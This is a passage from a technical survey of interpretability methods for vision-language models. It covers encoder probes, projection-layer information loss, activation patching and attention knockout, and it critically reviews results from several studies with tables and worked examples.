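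Suppose a hypothetical model makes 200 errors. The probe finds no evidence in 30 of them, and in 100 of them after the noise is added, so $N=0.15$ and $N_-=0.50$. The bound is $1-0.15/0.50=0.70$, so at least 140 of the errors are utilisation failures. Under the assumption, the probe finds no evidence in at least half of the errors that lack it. It found none in only 30 errors, so at most 60 can have lacked it.

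The real lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Photographs with everything except the object blurred gave an upper bound, but the blurring barely raised the detection rate in LLaVA (from 86.5% to 88.8%), so that bound is not very informative.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody knows which errors truly lack evidence. It could fail if the probe relies on associations. The word "yellow" might rank highly at image patches showing a banana because bananas are usually yellow, even if the colour information was lost. In the invented example, if the probe identified only 30% of the cases without evidence, 100 errors could have lacked it, and the true share of utilisation failures could be as low as 50%.

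The probe's task is also easier than the model's, because the annotations determine which patches the probe reads, while the model has to locate the traffic light itself. Some of the evidence may also become recognisable too late for the model to use. In Qwen, the evidence about colours and objects rose sharply only near the end of the backbone, and the positions that produce the answer can collect information from the visual tokens only through the attention layers that remain. VELens would still count this late evidence because it combines all layers.

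If the probe has found real visual evidence, the vision encoder captured it and the projection preserved it, since the visual tokens in these models have no other source of information about the photograph. A negative result is harder to explain because the encoder may not have captured the detail, the projection may have lost it, or the probe may have failed.

To test the split between the two kinds of error, Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention from text tokens to the object's patches by about 7.4 at every layer, before renormalising. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others, but made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. As predicted, the change helped more when the probe had found evidence. However, about three quarters of those errors remained, so weak attention to the object's patches can be only part of the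 explanation.

The method needs someone to mark the object first. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) avoids this by taking the relevant regions from the model's own deep layers and masking according to attention. Without training, this improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

### Relations between separate parts of an image

The natural place to look for an object's colour or coordinates is in the patches that cover it. The direction of an arrow between two nodes is harder to find, because it depends on two letters and a line that may be far apart. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo et al., 2026) studied this with synthetic diagrams of five lettered nodes. Qwen3-VL-8B did well on the colour of a particular edge (80.6%, where guessing would give 12.5%) and on whether an edge existed (81.2%, against 50%). On the direction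 of an edge it scored 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

In the vision encoder, probes could read a node's colour and shape from the patches around it, and did so more accurately in deeper layers. They could read counts from almost everywhere, even empty background. Their accuracy for edge properties stayed close to chance in every encoder layer. In the backbone, accuracy for most properties rose sharply at the text tokens that name the nodes in question. Edge direction became readable from the model's activations, even though the model's answers about it were close to chance.

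The model is right about edge colour four times out of five, which it could hardly be if the encoder's output lacked that information. Probing only the encoder might still suggest that the edges are missing, because a probe restricted to one patch cannot combine information from several patches as the backbone can. A patch in the middle of a line, for example, may contain the line's colour but not the letters at its ends.

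Probes that average all the patches run into a similar problem. Say each patch vector is simply the sum of a colour part and a shape part. A picture of a red square and a blue circle then has the same total as a picture of a blue square and a red circle:

$$(\text{red}+\text{square})+(\text{blue}+\text{circle})=(\text{blue}+\text{square})+(\text{red}+\text{circle})$$

No probe on the averaged patch activations can distinguish the two pictures, although a probe on the separate patches easily can. A probe can also fail because it had too few training examples. Poor results from a probe trained on averaged activations and few examples are therefore weak evidence that an encoder has missed something, particularly for tasks that combine several objects.

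Yoshida and colleagues report the best patch for each layer, which makes the positive results look somewhat stronger than they are. With two possible answers and 200 test diagrams per layout, the accuracy of a guessing probe would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of 300 independent guessing probes would score about 60%. Neighbouring patches are not independent, which lowers this figure, but a best score slightly above 50% is still no sign of information. The near-chance results for edges in the encoder are therefore weak evidence that edges can be read there, even with scoring that favours positive results. The finding that paths of several arrows are readable in the backbone is also shaky, since accuracy there was only slightly above the guessing rate.

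The encoder results also depend on the type of diagram. On flowcharts with text labels and conventional layouts, probes could recover every property tested from the encoder, including edge direction, but the model's answers about direction were exactly at chance.

The evidence so far points to the backbone as the source of errors in identifying the colour or material of a marked object, judging depth and matching points. Chart coordinates are intact when they leave the encoder, so errors in reading them arise in the projection, in the backbone or in how the two fit together. Encoders look weakest on relations such as arrows, but part of that weakness comes from the probes. The best candidates for true encoder failures are among the errors in which VELens found no evidence. The lower bounds imply that representation failures of all kinds account for at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39.0%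 of Qwen's.

Some errors seem to come from the representations themselves. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* derives a direction in the activations for each of various visual concepts, in Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models. Pushing the activations along one of these directions can make a model report a red flower as blue. The overlap between directions correlated strongly with specific patterns of error. Two colours with almost the same direction will be hard to tell apart for any later layer that relies on it. This is a different problem from a model failing to use clear evidence.

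### Blurred evidence and unchanged answers

Another way to compare an encoder with an answer is to damage the image and see which of them changes. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the picture that each question was about and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved:

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\|\,f(\cdot\mid x_\sigma,q)\big)$$

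Here $x$ is the image, $x_\sigma$ the blurred version and $q$ the question, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. In six VLMs on three sets of questions, between 40% and 97% of the examples had a value below 0.05, so the blur hardly mattered. On 83 such examples, linear probes on the models' own vision encoders distinguished blurred from clean images with 72–79% accuracy, but the blur changed the most likely answer token in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed tokens from the probe accuracy, obtains a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 for each model, and attributes it to a failure to route visual information to the output.

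Subtracting the model's score from the probe's accuracy exaggerates the disconnect. A probe that guessed would be right half the time, and a model that never changed its answer would score zero, so the gap would be 0.5 even if the encoder had captured no relevant information. Qwen3-VL's output was also already known to be insensitive to the 83 examples, and the other models' outputs tend to be insensitive to the same ones.

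A more basic problem is that the probe detects blur, which may not affect the answer to the question. If a dog in a photograph is still recognisable after blurring, a good model should give the same answer both times. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about the objects in a photograph, Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of examples. On MMVP, which tests finer visual distinctions, it made fewer errors in the least sensitive fifth (15%) than in the most sensitive fifth (25%). Zhang therefore recommends the measure as one signal among several. It identifies answers that may not depend on the relevant part of the image, but unlike VELens it does not test whether the activations contain the correct answer.

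### Readable, used and new

Even a probe for the correct answer cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by replacing the vectors at readable patches with an average vector, then doing the same to an equal number of random patches and comparing the damage. At the input to Qwen3-VL's backbone, replacing the patches from which a node's shape was readable reduced performance by 52.0 percentage points more than replacing random patches. Halfway through, the difference was 10.4 points. Near the last layer it was zero, although the shape was about as readable there as before. By then the necessary information had probably already moved to the text positions, and the copy left in the visual tokens no longer affected the answer. A probe on those late visual tokens could therefore identify the shape correctly even when the model was about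 to answer wrongly.

The 52-point drop shows that the patches matter, but not that the model uses the particular direction the probe found, because replacing a whole vector removes everything at that patch.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the first version of the diagram study, some probes identified the colour of node A almost perfectly by outputting whichever colour was in the patch. This is always correct at node A's position and requires no information about which node is which. The shortcut stopped working when the team added diagrams without a node A, which the probe had to label "absent".

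A linear probe's accuracy can also rise from one layer to the next without any new information about the click. In the two-button example, suppose a layer stores the layout and the instruction as two numbers, each 0 or 1. Together they determine the correct side, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, because no straight line separates the two "left" cases from the two "right" ones. If the next layer computes the exclusive or of the two numbers and stores it as a third, the probe's accuracy rises from 75% to 100%.

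This jump could be the point where the agent uses the layout and the instruction to choose a side. But it could equally be a change of format that doesn't affect the action. Finding out which requires an experiment that changes the activations.

Shuffling the labels is a common check that removes some of the ambiguity. The researcher randomly reassigns the correct answers among the examples, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times. The probe trained on the real labels should beat nearly all of the shuffled ones, for instance 95%. If the researcher also picks the best patch or layer in every shuffled run, the comparison accounts for the luck involved in that choice.

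A *control task* tests how much the probe can memorise. For example, the researcher might give each of 50 icons a random label and use that label in every screenshot where the icon appears. Because the labels have no meaning, a probe can do well on new screenshots only by recognising each icon and memorising its label. A probe that scores 92% on the real task and 55% on the control is more convincing than one that scores 92% and 88%, because the second could have memorised the real answers too.

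Neither check detects a shortcut that correlates with the correct answer. The encoder probe that is right 90% of the time because most instructions say Approve would easily pass the first check, since shuffling the labels would lower its accuracy to about 50%. Detecting this kind of error requires different data, such as a balanced set of instructions or the diagrams without a node A.

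## What the projection keeps and what it changes

In most models the projection receives only the encoder's vectors, so it cannot choose between Approve and Decline. But it could make the two buttons hard to tell apart, and the backbone would then have to choose from poor information.

### Three designs and their sizes

The three projections that Li and colleagues compared differ in how much they compress the image.

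| Model | Vectors in | Vectors out | Numbers out per number in | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 of length 1,024 | 576 of length 4,096 | 4.0 | 21M |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 of length 1,280 | 144 of length 3,584 | 0.7 | 45M |
| Idefics2 | 576 of length 1,152 | 64 of length 4,096 | 0.4 | 743M |

LLaVA's tenth visual token describes the tenth patch, while each of Qwen2.5-VL's tokens covers the area of four patches. Idefics2's projection, a perceiver resampler, uses 64 learned query vectors to collect information from the image. InstructBLIP's projection also uses learned queries, but it takes the instruction as input too. Idefics2's output vectors don't correspond to fixed positions in the image, and the backbone receives only the information collected through those 64 queries.

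The ratio of numbers is only a rough guide to information loss. Neighbouring patches of a plain grey toolbar have nearly the same content, so a projection can merge them and lose little. Merging four patches that contain a small checkbox and its label is riskier.

### Neighbours before and after the projection

Li and colleagues first asked whether images that are close together in the encoder's output remain close after the projection. They averaged each image's patch vectors into one vector and found its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other images, before and after. The overlap ratio for image $x$ is

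$$\mathcal R(x,k)=\frac{\big|\mathcal N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap \mathcal N_{\text{after}}(x,k)\big|}{k}$$

where each $\mathcal N$ is a set of $k$ neighbours. Suppose the three images nearest to a photograph of a kettle show another kettle, a teapot and a jug before the projection, and the same kettle, the same teapot and a car after it. Two of the three neighbours remain, so the ratio is 0.67.

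On three sets of photographs, the projections in LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of each image's nearest neighbours. LLaVA's best result was 61.6%, with $k=100$ neighbours. Qwen2.5-VL's projection lost nearly 90% of the neighbours.

To test whether this reordering does harm, the team used photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, they checked whether the nearest other photograph showed the same species (recall at 1), and whether any of the five nearest did (recall at 5). They measured closeness by ordinary distance and by inner product, which multiplies two vectors element by element and adds up the results. The table gives percentages before and after the projection.

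| Model | Recall at 1, distance | Recall at 5, distance | Recall at 5, inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 8.34 → 6.16 | 21.82 → 17.22 | 24.78 → 20.49 |
| Idefics2 | 13.10 → 10.87 | 30.81 → 25.28 | 30.98 → 25.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.23 → 10.65 | 11.74 → 26.44 | 24.23 → 26.70 |

Qwen2.5-VL's projection disrupts images' nearest neighbours far more than the other two projections do, yet it is the only one that makes birds easier to retrieve. By the data-processing inequality, the projection cannot have added information about the species.

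The overlap ratio measures geometry, which can change without any loss of information. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) points out that neighbours stay the same when a space is rotated but not when it is stretched unevenly. For example, if image A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2), A's nearest neighbour is B. If a projection multiplies the first coordinate by three, B moves to (3, 0) and C becomes the nearest. A linear probe would do equally well on either version, because it could divide its first weight by three.

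The inner-product column suggests that something similar happened in Qwen2.5-VL. The encoder vectors gave a recall at 5 of 11.74 by distance and 24.23 by inner product, so they already contained much of the information about species, arranged in a way that ordinary distance captured poorly. The projection's apparent gain is 14.7 points by distance but only 2.5 by inner product.

Li and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. LLaVA's developers froze the vision encoder, while Qwen's continued to train theirs. The backbone receives only the projection's output, so nothing in continued training pushes the encoder to keep similar images close together before the projection.

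For LLaVA and Idefics2, recall fell by either measure, which is some evidence of real degradation. But within each model, images that kept more of their neighbours were only slightly easier to retrieve (rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.28). The overlap ratio also depended on how the team averaged and compared the vectors, ranging from 0.38 to 0.55 for LLaVA with ten neighbours.

### Reconstructing the encoder's output

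The overlap ratio gives one number per image and cannot show which part of the image suffered. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network, $f_\theta$, to recover the encoder's patch vectors from the projection's output. The error at the patch in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}(x,i,j)=\big\|\psi(x)_{(i,j)}-f_\theta(\mathrm{CONN}(\psi(x)))_{(i,j)}\big\|_2^2$$

Each reconstruction network was larger than the projection it had to reverse, with 27 million parameters for LLaVA and over 840 million for the other two models.

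They then compared the errors with the models' answers on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people, in which annotators have marked the region that contains the answer. For one photograph, the question was "What is the fifth number?" and LLaVA answered 18. The fifth number was an 8, and patches over it were among the ten with the highest error. Across the dataset, LLaVA was less accurate when the patches containing the answer had high errors, and slightly more accurate when irrelevant patches did. Idefics2 was less accurate when either kind of patch had high errors. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

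Captions followed the same pattern. On a standard score for similarity to human captions, LLaVA averaged 74.0 on the quarter of images with the highest error and 87.0 on the quarter with the lowest. Idefics2 scored 40.8 and 66.1.

These correlations do not show that the projection caused the wrong answers. A small, blurred 8 may be hard to reconstruct and also hard for the backbone to read, even if the projection passes on everything the encoder captured. Difficult digits like this could be the whole explanation for LLaVA, but generally poor photographs could not, since errors in the irrelevant patches did not lower its accuracy.

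A high error may also come from the reconstruction network, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced LLaVA's reconstruction network, a 27-million-parameter MLP, with a 40-million-parameter transformer, the error on VizWiz rose from 0.050 to 0.237, although the projection was the same. They used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the choice of network may partly explain why those models had higher errors on everyday photographs (0.796 and 1.069) than LLaVA (0.087).

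The figure for Qwen2.5-VL is also suspicious because it is 1.069 on all five datasets. The team rescaled the vectors before training, so if the reported errors are averages per number, as their size suggests, a network that always output the average vector would score about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's reconstruction network probably learned almost nothing, which would also explain why its errors don't predict the model's answers.

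*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) gives a clearer example of reconstruction failing even though the information is still there. Its method recovered short pieces of text from the visual tokens of Gemma 4 and Fuyu, which have no vision encoder, in 21 and 22 of 24 images respectively. It recovered no text from Qwen3-VL, InternVL or LLaVA-1.5, although it could tell where the text was. But InternVL models can read text in images, and they get that text only from the visual tokens, so the tokens must have contained the letters in a form that the backbone could use but the reconstruction method could not.

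### Probes on both sides of the projection

A more direct approach is to train the same kind of probe before and after the projection. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this with six small VLMs, two of which were training variants of the same model. In a driving simulator, they created street scenes that differed in only one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way a bicycle faced, and placed the object 5 to 50 metres from the camera. They probed every layer of the encoder and backbone as well as the projection's output, and rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

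In the counting task, scores dipped slightly at the projection in Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, then rose above their earlier level in the backbone. The backbone can get the number of pedestrians only through the projection, so the information it recovered must have passed through there, and the dip came from a change in format.

The direction an object faces was the exception. InternVL3.5's projection, unlike those of the other models, was a strong bottleneck for it, and the backbone did not make up the loss. This is the most likely case of a projection losing information, but the test used 100 images per distance. It also averaged vectors over the left and right parts of the picture, so individual visual tokens may still have contained the direction. For distant objects, scores were already low in the encoder, so the projection was not the main cause.

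The study also tested whether probes could detect if a truck's left or right blinker was on. Probes on vectors averaged over the whole image scored close to zero throughout the encoder. The answer became readable only in the middle of the backbone, where the score at short distances jumped from about 10% to 90% within one or two layers. In the backbone, the probe also received the vector at the last text position, which can contain information from both the image and the question. The projection had evidently not already computed the answer.

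Studies with ordinary photographs mostly find small losses. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed LLaVA-13B on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and accuracy fell from 71.97% before the projection to 70.83% after it. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared probes at both points with the model's written answers. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 are below, in per cent.

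| Task | Before projection | After projection | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

The birds come from the same collection that Li and colleagues used. In their test, LLaVA's recall at 1 fell by about a quarter after the projection, while the probe here lost only one-twentieth of its accuracy. Unlike a search by distance, a trained probe can adjust to a new arrangement of the vectors. Accuracy falls another 53 points between the projection and the written answer. Part of that gap arises because the probe trained on labelled birds, while the model has to connect what it received with the names of species.

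Chandhok and colleagues attribute the low scores on spatial relations to the vision encoder. But LLaVA's written answers scored higher than both probes, and a larger version reached 74%, so the encoder and projection must have passed on more spatial information than the probes detected. The probes used vectors averaged over the whole image, which removes most of the spatial arrangement they were meant to detect.

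### When visual tokens resemble text

A projection could preserve every detail in a form that the backbone cannot use at first. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this by training only a linear projection between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen Gemma 2 language model. They then applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that had been trained only on text. These networks rewrite the language model's activations as a small number of active features, each with a description in words. In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed visual tokens badly, and the feature descriptions rarely matched the image. Both measures reached the level of text only around layer 18 of 26. If visual tokens take that long to acquire a usable meaning, few layers remain to act on it. *Too Late to Recall*, by the same group, offers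 a related explanation for why many VLMs recall facts less well than the language models they are built on: the model must identify what is in the picture before it can retrieve facts about it.

Later work suggests that layer 18 is specific to one model and one method. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same delay in two Gemma models, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B the visual tokens did not come to resemble text at any depth. When they added the SAE's reconstruction error to the projection's training objective, visual tokens matched text features well from the first layer in every model. Scores on standard tests rose in some models and fell in others, so an early match with text features does not guarantee better answers.

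In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion by comparing visual tokens with the vectors that words have inside whole sentences, taken from several layers of the language model. A GPT-5 judge found that the closest matches described the image for 68% of visual tokens, averaged over 15 VLMs and all layers, compared with 32% using the model's input word vectors and 24% using the logit lens. Most visual tokens had meaningful matches even at the language model's input, including in models built on LLaMA 3. Those matches usually came from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16. The projection seems to produce vectors that resemble those of words the model has already processed in context, which may be why SAEs trained on early layers fail to recognise them.

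This also weakens an argument by Jing and colleagues. They found almost no similarity (0.03 to 0.06, where 1 is identical) between projected images and the input word vectors of their captions, and suggested that poor alignment might cause hallucinations. Input word vectors were probably the wrong comparison. But Krojer and colleagues did not test whether their interpretations affect the models' answers, so we still don't know how the backbone uses the projected image vectors.

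### Faults the projection can cause

The projection seems necessary for keeping vision and language aligned. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that giving the backbone's middle layers the encoder's raw features through a small adapter disrupted this alignment. The paper attributes the disruption to the features skipping the trained projection. So bypassing the projection is not an easy way to recover any details it drops.

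There is evidence that the projection loses specific details in some models, such as the direction of a bicycle in InternVL3.5 and perhaps some small digits in LLaVA. The evidence doesn't show that projections in general discard half of what the encoder captured, though the overlap ratios might suggest it. All of these results come from models that answer questions about images, and losing a detail matters to an agent only if the right action depends on it.

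In an agent with a standard projection, the pattern of errors could help identify their cause. If the projection has made the Approve and Decline buttons indistinguishable, the agent would confuse them whichever one the instruction names. But if the agent clicks correctly in either layout when the instruction names Approve, and fails only when the instruction names Decline, the projection must have preserved the difference between the buttons, and the fault lies in how the backbone uses the instruction.

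## Interventions on models that answer questions about images

To find out whether a model uses a fact that a probe can recover, researchers change activations during a run and check whether the output changes. They have mostly done this with VLMs that answer short questions about pictures, because the answer is often a single token whose probability is easy to compare between runs.

### Patching activations and blocking attention

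Activation patching needs two inputs with different correct answers. Suppose the question is "What colour is the square?" One picture shows a red square, and a second picture shows the same square in blue. The experiment has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the red square and gives "red" a probability of 0.90. The researcher saves the activations at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the blue square, and the probability of "red" is 0.05.
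3. In the patched run, the model receives the blue square again, but at one layer the researcher overwrites some of the activations with those saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The result is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If overwriting the visual tokens at layer 8 raises the probability of "red" to 0.73, then $R=(0.73-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)=0.80$. The following invented results illustrate the same test at another layer and position.

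| Overwritten positions | Layer 8 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens | 0.73 ($R=0.80$) | 0.05 ($R=0$) |
| Final position | 0.05 ($R=0$) | 0.90 ($R=1$) |

Somewhere between these layers, information about the colour moves from the visual tokens to the final position, where the model produces its answer. A probe might still decode "red" from the visual tokens at layer 24, but those tokens no longer affect the answer.

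Attention knockout needs only one input. The researcher adds a mask $M$ to the match scores between queries $Q$ and keys $K$ before they become weights:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of each query vector. The mask is $-\infty$ for every blocked pair of positions and zero for every permitted pair. Blocked weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that the total is still one. If the final position gives a weight of 0.5 to the image, 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to everything else, blocking the image changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

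### Necessary and sufficient parts

Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide by Heimersheim and Nanda, uses a small circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace" to show that the two tests can give different results. In this circuit, an attention head passes on "Nobel", and a neuron detects it together with "Peace". Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the circuit, so all four are necessary, but restoring the neuron's output is enough to repair it, while restoring only one of the words is not.

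A model may hold two copies of a fact. If the final position can get "red" from either the visual tokens or the word "square", corrupting only one copy leaves the answer unchanged, and restoring either one after both are corrupted recovers it, so each copy is sufficient but not necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a component "the mechanism" just because patching it changed the output, since patching other components might have had the same effect.

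In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied seven VLMs and found a band of 1.3 to 4.4 layers in which the visual tokens and the text tokens after them both held copies of the information needed to answer, so restoring either group alone could recover the answer. They also point out that corrupting all the visual tokens in a clean run produces exactly the same state as restoring all the text tokens after them in a corrupted run, because in both cases the later layers receive corrupted visual tokens and clean text tokens. A test of whether the visual tokens are necessary is therefore also a test of whether the text tokens are sufficient.

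### Early tracing and the trouble with noise

Causal tracing, the original form of activation patching for language models, corrupts the input by adding random noise to the vectors of a few words. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) tried this on LLaVA in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They had to add noise to 576 visual tokens as well as the words that referred to the picture. With so much noise, restoring individual layers could hardly bring back the correct answer, so the method failed to show which layers mattered.

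They then kept the image the same and changed the question. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" in "Which city is this building located in?" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the image. Restoring the activations of MLP layers 1 to 4 had a large effect on the probability of the original answer, "Seattle". For similar questions in the text-only language model, the layers with a large effect were 4 to 7.

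This experiment can't show how the image reaches the answer, because in LLaVA the picture comes before the question, so changing the question leaves the visual tokens identical in both runs. The early MLP layers probably help the model turn "this building" into facts about a particular building. Basu and colleagues also edited one of these layers, which raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong. This shows that editing the layer is an effective way to change an answer, but the model may have stored the original fact elsewhere.

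Another solution is to replace noise with a matched image. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) used pairs of photographs that differed in one main respect, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. In BLIP, an older VLM, patching between these pairs produced large effects in the middle MLP layers. With random noise added to the image instead, patching produced a large effect only in the last MLP layer. Pairs made by editing photographs with an image generator gave much the same pattern as the matched photographs.

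These comparisons used the same model and patched the same components, so changing the corruption alone moved the apparent location. Noise can push activations outside the range the model encountered in training. A patch may then score well because it repairs this damage, even if it contributes little to distinguishing a puppy from a goat.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

Information in the visual tokens can reach the final position directly or through the question's tokens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found evidence for the second route by blocking attention in four LLaVA models. General information about the image passed into the question's tokens in the lower layers, followed by details of the objects that the question mentioned in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the resulting information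 moved from the question's tokens to the final position.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) reports similar results for image descriptions. When the generated words could not attend to the image, the descriptions still had an F1 score of 0.4, because information about the image still reached them through the prompt's tokens. The descriptions failed completely when the prompt's tokens could not attend to the image.

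The attention-head study *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a different route. Its question was "What is the main object in the image?" Switching off one attention head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit in 80% of cases, probably because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore switched off many different groups of heads and fitted a linear regression:

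$$\hat\pi(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

The vector $x$ has a 1 for each head left on and a 0 for each head cut off from the image. The score $\pi$ is the answer's logit, rescaled to be 0 with all heads off and 1 with all on, and $\theta$ estimates each head's contribution. This simple model explained more than 77% of the variation in $\pi$ in all ten VLMs tested. A head's contribution had no significant correlation with how much it attended to the image.

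Kim and colleagues then kept only the heads needed to reach 80% of the original score and blocked image information from one text token at a time. Blocking it from the question's words had little effect. The important positions were the final token and the role tokens just before it, which mark the start of the assistant's reply. When only these tokens could receive image information, LLaVA-1.5-7B preserved 97.7% of the logit obtained with the reduced set of heads. This guarantees only about 78% relative to the full model (0.977 × 0.80), so a smaller amount of image information may still flow through the question's words.

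Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found both routes in the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used matched pairs of pictures for which the same question has different answers. In one test, they kept the visual tokens from the first picture and replaced the question tokens' activations at every layer with those from the second, so the two groups of tokens contained conflicting evidence. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the evidence in the question tokens.

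| Task | Simple shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Locating an object in the image | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| Relating one object's position to another's | 98.0 | 91.4 |

Differences in task and prompt format may help explain why the earlier studies' results differed. Naming the main object is a recognition task, which Qwen3-VL solves by the direct route. Zhang and colleagues included questions about spatial relations, and many of their questions listed the possible answers. When Salazar and colleagues listed the answers in the prompt, object recognition also shifted toward the question's tokens. Paraphrasing the question did not change the route.

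Attention knockout alone would not have revealed the direct route from the image to the final position. Blocking attention from the final position to the image at every layer did not reduce recognition accuracy, even though patching showed that the model normally relied on this route. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image lowered accuracy on spatial relations in natural images by 34.9 percentage points. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model can switch to the question's tokens when the direct route is unavailable.

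To test this, they gave the model a picture of random noise and inserted the question-token activations from the original run. The model answered between 82% and 100% of the questions correctly, including recognition questions. The question tokens therefore contain enough information to answer them, even when the model doesn't normally use it. But the knockout may also have left another path open for image information, because it did not block the role tokens, which carried much of that information in Kim and colleagues' study.

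The choice of score can also cause confusion. In one test with simple shapes, the restored probability of the correct location was close to zero, yet accuracy was 100%. In 399 of 400 cases the model answered "center", which was not a permitted answer, but it always ranked the correct answer first among the four permitted ones.

In some models, image information reaches the text through a much narrower route. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) examines Chameleon, a single model that handles both images and text. In the 7-billion-parameter version, blocking text tokens from attending to the token that marks the end of the image lowered accuracy on general visual questions from 0.51 to 0.25 and image classification accuracy from 0.46 to 0.01. Blocking the last token of the image itself lowered accuracy on visual questions to 0.42 and left classification accuracy unchanged.

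### Influential patches outside the object

Kim and colleagues also found that LLaVA used only some of the visual tokens over the main object, along with a few from the background. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found a similar mismatch in the vision encoder. They began with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a description. For each patch and layer, they restored one clean activation in a noisy run and measured how much of the lost score it recovered. Across 100 samples, this recovery correlated at only 0.062 with the patch's overlap with the described object. In six larger VLMs, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

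The paper's measure of overlap makes some of these results hard to interpret. It divides the area shared by a patch and the object's box by the total area they cover, so a patch inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. The paper's example of an influential patch with little overlap scores 0.049, so it could lie entirely within the target. Differences in object size could also weaken the correlation if the calculation pools images. But other influential patches had no overlap at all, so the mismatch is at least partly real.

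Attention in the encoder moves information between patches, so the vector for a patch of wall may contain information about the person standing in front of it. An influential background patch therefore does not show that the model ignored the object. Similarly, a probe that reads only the patches over a button could miss information about the button stored elsewhere.

The useful information may still be concentrated in a few tokens. Bhutani and colleagues ranked encoder tokens by their estimated effect on the answer. In four VLMs, restoring the top 12 to 23 tokens recovered half as many answers as restoring all the encoder tokens. It took about four to fifteen times as many randomly selected tokens to achieve the same recovery.

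### When the image has done its work

Bhutani and colleagues also measured how far into the backbone the visual tokens continue to affect the answer. They blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs until the models made mistakes, then restored the clean visual tokens at successive backbone layers. The table shows the layer at which restoring all the later text tokens began to correct half the errors and the layer at which restoring the visual tokens stopped doing so, after adjusting for the starting scores.

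| Model | Backbone layers | Text tokens reach half | Visual tokens fall below half | Depth of second crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 31% |
| Idefics3 8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 33% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 55% |

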